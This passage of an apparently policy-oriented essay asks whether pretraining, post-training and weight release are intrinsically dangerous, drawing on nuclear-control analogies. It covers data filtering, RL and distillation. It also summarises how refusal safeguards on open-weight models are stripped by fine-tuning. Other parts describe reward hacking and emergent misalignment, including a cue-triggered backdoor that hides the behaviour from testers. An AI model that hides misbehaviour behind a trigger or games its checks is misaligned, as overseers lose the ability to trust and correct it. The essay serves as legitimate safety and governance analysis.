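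Later experiments suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which any text can teach them, while larger models also learn what is specific to a subject.

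Nobody knows whether this trend continues in leading models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who holds the weights can add the missing knowledge later, and the computing for this is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning even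 the largest model on the missing sequences closed the gap for less than $80.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) presents a method that makes restoration harder. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the filtered documents in one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the lost performance in their largest model took twenty times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone, though the amount was still tiny, as the comparison below shows.

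| Experiment | Largest model | Material removed | Fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biothreat texts | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Under 0.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | Medical texts | 0.1 million tokens | 0.0005% |
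| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | Medical texts | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |

The rows use different tests, so they show the order of magnitude, not a ranking. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50. By the formula in the first section, pretraining a model of that size takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which costs roughly $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

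The data may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But most viral sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data as well as to the models.

These figures narrow the second premise. Fine-tuning could restore a whole subject with a tiny fraction of the original training because pretraining had already given the model the general ability to learn it. Dangerous texts can therefore be added after pretraining, but the general ability takes far more compute to build, and so far nobody has found a substitute that needs much less.

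### What filtering does not reach

A model can also use information it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about biological threats together with the abstract that contained the answer, and the models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same tool without the model, which limits how much help the model adds. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards held when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

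Skills are harder to filter than facts. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity papers and measured how well the model then predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a network. Hacking draws on programming, reading documentation and finding mistakes, all of which developers want their models to do. Planning has no subject matter of its own, so a filter would have nothing to detect. None of the experiments described here tested whether filtering could remove either skill.

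Even within biology, hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from benign knowledge because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures (*Mark, Don't Erase*, 2026). Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where the overlap is large. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. Filtering toxic text has not reliably removed these propensities, perhaps because a model can behave badly without precise facts.

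A developer can confine what a model learns from dangerous material to removable parts of the network instead of deleting the material from the training data. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a network and directed most of the learning from each dangerous subject into one of them. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering, so one training run could yield a restricted model for the public and a fuller one for approved laboratories. When half the training data had no subject labels, the modules worked much better than filtering. An earlier method of this kind, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), removed nearly as much biology knowledge as filtering did.

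Developers differ in how they filter pretraining data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model describes filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

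### Few, costly and visible runs

Only a few companies can pay for a leading training run, and their data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Caputo argues that this concentration helped regulators, who could track chips and energy and place duties on rich companies instead of on users.

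Such estimates cover only a site's computing capacity, so an inspector would need access to the site or its records to confirm that a pretraining run was under way.

Some worrying runs cost little. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues use, pretraining their largest protein model would cost about $19,000. A university could afford that, and nobody outside would notice. Maiwald and colleagues warn that misuse of such models could help with the design of new pathogens, although their tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. The third premise therefore holds for the largest general-purpose models but fails for small specialised ones.

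### The objection that a model does nothing until it is run

A freshly pretrained model is a file that cannot act until someone runs it, so one could argue that control belongs at the later stages, where people give models tools and tasks. This is a good argument about accidents, because during pretraining a model only predicts text that the developer already has, and it has no tools to affect anything else.

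The argument that a base model does nothing on its own is weaker when the concern is misuse. Plutonium in a vault does nothing either, yet the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report classed its production as dangerous. A base model needs little further work before it is useful. O'Brien and colleagues tested their base models without training them to follow instructions, and in some tests they only put sixteen worked examples in the prompt.

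Acting early also helps because nobody can steal or publish the finished weights before a training run ends. Afterwards, control depends on keeping every copy secure. If regulators wait for harmful use, they have to monitor everyone who might hold a copy, whereas regulating the run requires monitoring only the developer.

### The four questions

Pretraining is necessary to build a new general-purpose model. Distillation does not avoid it, because the stronger teacher model had to be pretrained too. Someone who only wants to misuse a model can skip pretraining by downloading or stealing one. A single pretraining run can supply any number of copies, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium. Limits on new runs would therefore hold back future models without removing existing ones.

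A stage is also not intrinsically dangerous just because it is necessary, which is why the board left steel and electricity off its list. Harmless AI products depend on pretraining as much as dangerous ones do, but size could set some pretraining runs apart.

Whether a pretrained model would be dangerous after slight alteration also depends on its size. The models in the filtering experiments were too weak to be a serious threat, even with the filtered knowledge restored. But the experiments also show that a small alteration can restore that knowledge. A determined owner with the right data would need little else to make a far more capable base model dangerous.

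Pretraining can't be made safe against an operator who intends harm, because the operator chooses the training data. Filtering that data, like denaturing nuclear material, mainly hinders people who obtain the model or material later. But filtering delays them far less. Recovering denatured material could take years, whereas restoring what filtering had removed from the largest protein model took at most 20 hours on one chip.

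General-purpose models below some amount of pretraining probably pose no catastrophic risk, since small ones have been public for years without catastrophe. That threshold falls as training methods improve. The label "intrinsically dangerous" therefore fits the largest general-purpose runs, if models of that size do have catastrophic capabilities, but not pretraining as a whole. For small biological models, such as one trained only on viral proteins, the content of the training data is a better guide to danger than the size of the run.

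## Post-training

Post-training ranges from weeks of reinforcement learning on ten thousand chips to an evening of fine-tuning on one chip, and it also includes distillation. These methods differ so much in how much compute they use and what they add to a model that each needs to be assessed separately.

### The growth of reinforcement learning

At the start of 2025 reinforcement learning was still a small addition to pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares the chip-hours that three developers spent on each:

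| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million chip-hours | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Reflection AI's Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The last row is partly guesswork, because Thinking Machines disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many chips it used. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a similar case in its announcement *Introducing Composer 1.5*. It scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, and post-training used more compute than pretraining had.

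Lambert also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute is divided. In this estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of post-training, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the chip-hours because so much of it is inference.

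Analysts disagree about how much developers gain from spending on reinforcement learning (RL). Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes the shift from pretraining to RL and argues that it is inefficient. A pass-or-fail score gives the model at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from every token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on this and that methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

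Post-training produces large gains in ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal figures on 4 December 2026, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* summarises. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different data and the test settings varied. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, eighteen months of the company's progress came from post-training alone.

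### Measuring ability with pass@k

A higher score after reinforcement learning does not show whether the training gave the model a new ability or made it do reliably what it used to do once in a hundred attempts. If the second is true, the base model already had the ability, which strengthens the case for controlling pretraining.

Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

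pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning it solves the first in 60% of attempts and the second in none. The average scores are:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

On a single attempt the trained model is five times as good. Given a hundred attempts, the base model solves more of the test.

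*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a training run that the researchers did themselves, success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% at one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

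A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was sound throughout. They also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that the base model already tended to write solutions of that kind. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time made models more reliable within a range that pretraining had fixed, and often narrowed that range.

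There is a mechanical reason to expect this. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per problem, over 99% of groups would contain no success.

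### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the measure and counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that count, the trained models did better at every value of k. Yue and colleagues had checked only a few dozen solutions by hand, which isn't enough to rule this out.

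Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 on longer problems also rose, by up to 42%. Pretraining still limited where the models could apply their skill. They could solve problems in a new setting, such as a story about a school instead of a zoo, if that setting had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less.

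Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, examined that limit more closely with two simple operations on strings of digits. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but none combined them correctly on any test problem. Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the three. The third rose from zero to 48% because, according to the logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems by luck. Showing one of the other two models 100 worked combinations raised its success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning lengthened chains of skills only if earlier training had included some short chains, though it cites an earlier experiment in which models learned to combine skills without such examples.

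Agents are a separate case because an agent can use what it finds in one search to decide what to look for in the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. The base model solved 77, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the trained model gained five questions and lost one, and chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved 73, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that it solved.

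Most of these gains depend on tasks that pretraining had barely covered. Pretraining covers mathematics heavily, and there the latest experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 school problems that one model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write nearly all of each solution and used the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different next tokens, about 4% of the time. The success rate on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain.

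Part of the dispute is about what should count as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on simple steps can produce solutions the base model never had. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will finish about one attempt in a million. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will finish about one in eight. The base model could already do every step, but sampling from it until it completed the whole task would have been impractical. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in a number puzzle, where trained models reused familiar subtasks in arrangements they had not seen before. Pass@k does not reveal this change.

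These results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, but only by building on things it can already sometimes do. The experiments used small models and training runs far smaller than those of 2026, so it remains unclear how much a very long run could add.

### Why eliciting an ability can be enough

The dispute matters less to the question of control than it may seem, because reliability is a large part of some dangerous capabilities. A success rate of one in a hundred is good enough when a computer can check every attempt, as it can with a mathematical answer. It is much less useful to someone breaking into a guarded network, where failures may alert the defenders, or designing a pathogen, where each test requires a laboratory.

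Reinforcement learning could be dangerous even if it only concentrated a model's existing abilities, for the same reason that uranium enrichment is dangerous. An enrichment plant concentrates the uranium-235 already in natural uranium, where it makes up less than 1%, without creating any more. The 1946 board readily called that dangerous.

Post-training can also go wrong without anyone intending harm. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a model may learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Zhang, Neubig and Yue reduced it by scoring the intermediate steps as well as the answer. This was easy with artificial arithmetic problems but would be harder in open-ended work. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which would add to these risks. Anthropic has an interest in that argument,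 having just reported how much it gains from reinforcement learning, but developers would still have the incentive he describes.

### Small-scale fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes far less money and data than pretraining. In the filtering experiments described in the previous section, it restored a model's knowledge of a filtered-out subject for under $100. A few thousand examples are often enough to change how a model behaves, sometimes in ways that the person doing the fine-tuning did not intend.

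In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans or offering dangerous advice. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

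In the same experiment, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the request explained that it was for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the one answering, and a model that learns to deceive programmers apparently learns something more general as well. In another version, the training data contained flawed code only when a particular cue appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.1% of questions without the cue and to a great many with it, so anyone testing it without knowing the cue would have judged it safe.

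A few hundred harmless examples can be enough to restore a model's normal behaviour, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and inspecting the training data may not be enough. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) studied small models and harmful examples that had little effect on their own. Adding contrasting clean examples could produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on a certain cue. A dataset with a low proportion of bad examples is therefore not necessarily safe.

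These experiments changed how models tend to behave but left their abilities roughly the same. A fine-tuned GPT-4o with ugly opinions is no more able to build a weapon than the original. The same effect would be more worrying in a far more capable model running as an agent inside a company, especially as the firm that fine-tuned it might have wanted only a programming assistant.

Fine-tuning is useful to someone who means harm mainly for restoring abilities a developer removed and for stripping the safeguards from published weights. It resembles the last of the board's three problems, making the material into a weapon, and is useless without a capable model. Controlling it directly would mean monitoring every hospital, firm and student that adapts a model. The European Union does not attempt this. It treats those who modify a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than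 a set share of the original training compute.

### Distillation

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large set of problems, collects the answers, usually discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes another model (the student) on the rest. Distillation gives the student complete worked solutions, even to problems it has never solved, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the student's own occasional successes.

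This is why distillation can do what ordinary reinforcement learning often can't. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 consistently outperformed its base model, at both small and large numbers of attempts. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model a teacher's worked solutions to only 20 problems near or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two methods directly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the same base model solved 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

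Fine-tuning a model on another model's outputs can cost far less than reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, R1's reinforcement learning cost about $280,000, while DeepSeek reportedly spent $10,000 on fine-tuning V3 with R1's outputs. The pretraining behind both cost about $5.3 million at the same rate. A model also needs enough general ability to learn from another model's outputs.

Developers routinely distil their own models. Lambert describes a recent method in which a company trains several teacher models, each specialising in one subject, and then distils them into a single final model. Xiaomi introduced the method, and DeepSeek and Nvidia have since used it.

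*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distilling another company's model is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the aim is a competing product. Chinese officials had already responded to the complaint in talks that July by calling distillation a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not settle whether a company may use it on a rival's model without permission.

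Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. The experiments fit the second view somewhat better. They clearly show that distillation transfers reasoning skills cheaply, but the Chinese companies still had to pretrain capable student models, and DeepSeek did a good deal of reinforcement learning itself. Nobody has published a measurement that separates these contributions.

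Distillation complicates a control regime because a student model can acquire some of a teacher model's abilities without anyone obtaining the teacher's weights. A company that sells access to the teacher can look for suspicious bulk requests, limit them, and refuse to answer on dangerous subjects. These measures are imperfect, since a distiller can spread requests over many accounts, and they don't help once the teacher's weights are public.

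### The four questions

| Question | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Small-scale fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary to a dangerous system? | Probably, for the most capable agents | Only to restore what a developer removed | No, it is a cheaper route |
| Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | Yes, if the base model is strong enough | Only if the original model nearly was | Yes, if the teacher was and the student is strong enough |
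| Safe whatever the operator wants? | No | No | Partly, while the teacher's owner controls access |
| Harmless below some amount? | Yes, but the amount depends on the base model | No useful amount | No useful amount, since 1,000 examples can be enough |

Large-scale reinforcement learning is the strongest candidate for being classed as intrinsically dangerous. It makes models reliable enough for long tasks, and only companies with a great many chips can do it at the scale of 2026. However, it is harder to detect than pretraining because a developer can spread the model's attempts at training tasks over several data centres, where they look like ordinary use. There is also no natural minimum size for a dangerous run. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning run cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the same run on a stronger base model would produce a stronger model. A limit would therefore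 have to take account of both the base model and the training added to it.

Small-scale fine-tuning would almost never be classed as intrinsically dangerous, because the danger lies in the original model. Distillation is an intermediate case. The student model's training run may be too small for inspectors to notice, so the practical way to control distillation is through the teacher model, whose owner sets the terms of access and decides whether to publish the weights.

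## Releasing the weights

Publishing a model's weights creates no new capabilities, dangerous or otherwise, because the published file is the same one the developer already had. But it gives anyone with suitable computers control over every later stage, including fine-tuning, scaffolding and use, which one company controlled before.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains why the protections on a model sold as a service, such as filter programs and monitoring for misuse, fail once the weights are public. Users can switch the filters off, and nobody has a central record of requests to check. In 2025, when outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model from the same year,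 which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one website.

Releasing a model's weights permanently gives up control over them. A government can shut down a reactor it regrets licensing, but it cannot find and delete every copy of a file. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that nuclear-style international control suits technologies with physical assets that authorities can monitor. Weights are files, so this kind of control doesn't suit them. Rules that work through the large cloud companies also don't reach people who run models on private machines, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*.

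### Safeguards compared with denaturing

Developers train many open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. Like the denaturing of nuclear material, this training is a safeguard only as long as it is hard to reverse. A government without the right plants would have needed one to three years to reverse denaturing.

For AI models, researchers measure this resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary refusal training and "unlearning" consistently fail within dozens of steps. Designers often report that their tougher safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers have broken even the best within several hundred steps. One likely reason is that designers prepare each safeguard for only a narrow range of alterations.

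In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. They altered each model using nine methods, trying 40 settings per method, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and convincing help). They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 after at least one alteration. The scores measure willingness to help, not whether the help would enable a real attack, and most of the models were small.

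Some developers release models whose safeguards are weak from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and found that their safeguards barely hindered the testing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped testers with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

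Filtering the pretraining data has proved more durable, but the experiments described earlier showed that anyone with the right texts can undo it cheaply. Safeguards also differ from denaturing because one person can strip them from a model and publish the result for everyone else, while a government would have had to purify every batch of denatured fuel. People have already shared thousands of models altered in this way.

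Developers could also release a model only in part, by keeping some of its layers on their own servers, tying it to secure chips, or encrypting it so that it runs only with their cooperation. But outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than needed. Casper and colleagues see these methods as trial stages that let a developer watch for misuse before a full release.

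### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because safeguards are so easy to remove, a developer that wants to know how dangerous it would be to release a model has to test what a determined owner could turn it into. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers played that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

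They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability on its internal risk scale. In biology, "High" means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

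The training substantially raised the biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

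In hacking, the training made little difference. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, but its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose by no more than chance could explain. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training could not raise scores by removing refusals. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably could not.

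OpenAI concluded that release would add little to the existing danger, and published the model. It had an interest in that conclusion, but its tests were tougher than the usual practice of testing a model as released. The team did not give the rival Chinese models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But gpt-oss may also have looked safer than it was, because the training sets were small, the scaffolding was simple, and the team did not put back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

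The verdict applies only to gpt-oss. Open-weight models have since become much stronger, especially as agents, where gpt-oss failed. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in a test, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

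### How far open models trail closed ones

Dangers from open-weight models usually appear first in closed ones, so the lag between the two matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

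Other measurements give longer lags, especially in hacking:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has shrunk. Epoch AI uses different tests, so the later figure does not show that the lag has grown again. UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but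 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag even longer.

On these figures, a control on release could achieve little if only some countries adopted it. The leading closed developers already keep their best weights private, and the open-weight models that catch up with them come from other companies. If the United States alone had banned release, the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag would still be 93 days. If China alone had banned it, the best one left might have been Ergo, and the lag would have been 84 days longer. To lengthen the lag further, both countries would need to ban release, as would any other country whose developers are close behind.

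Even a worldwide ban on releasing weights would control only publication. Developers who now trail by a few months would still train equally capable models, and each would have to keep its weights private indefinitely. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less before. A ban on release without a limit on training would therefore have to bind a growing number of developers, and if any one of them published its weights, the ban would fail for models of that ability.

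A delay can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders of computer networks can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Half a year is long enough to patch a lot of software, but it is short for preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for an engineered pathogen.

### The case for leaving release free

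Open weights make independent research possible. Many of the reinforcement learning experiments in the previous section depended on them, because outside researchers had to retrain the models themselves. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, credit DeepSeek-R1's release with letting independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. AISI's Model Transparency team also uses open weights for some of its work.

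Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers use open models and 71% use closed ones. A ban would therefore disrupt a large part of the software industry.

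Another argument for releasing weights is that it makes users less dependent on a few powerful firms. Anyone who has the weights can keep data private, adapt the model, and rely on it without the supplier changing or withdrawing it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. Neither needs a model close to the most capable, so these examples support allowing the release of weak models more than that of strong ones. But the worry about concentrated power applies most to strong models, because a more capable model gives its sole owner more power.

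People also disagree about whether open weights favour attack or defence. Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls his argument overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The argument for defence is stronger in hacking than in biology. Defenders against hacking can run the same model on their own software first, but a model that finds a dangerous biological design does not also produce the cure.

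American policy on open-weight models wavered during 2026. On 4 August the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test these models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include powerful ones in a voluntary testing scheme. Mozilla says Washington also considered a ban that summer but decided against it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

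### Marginal risk

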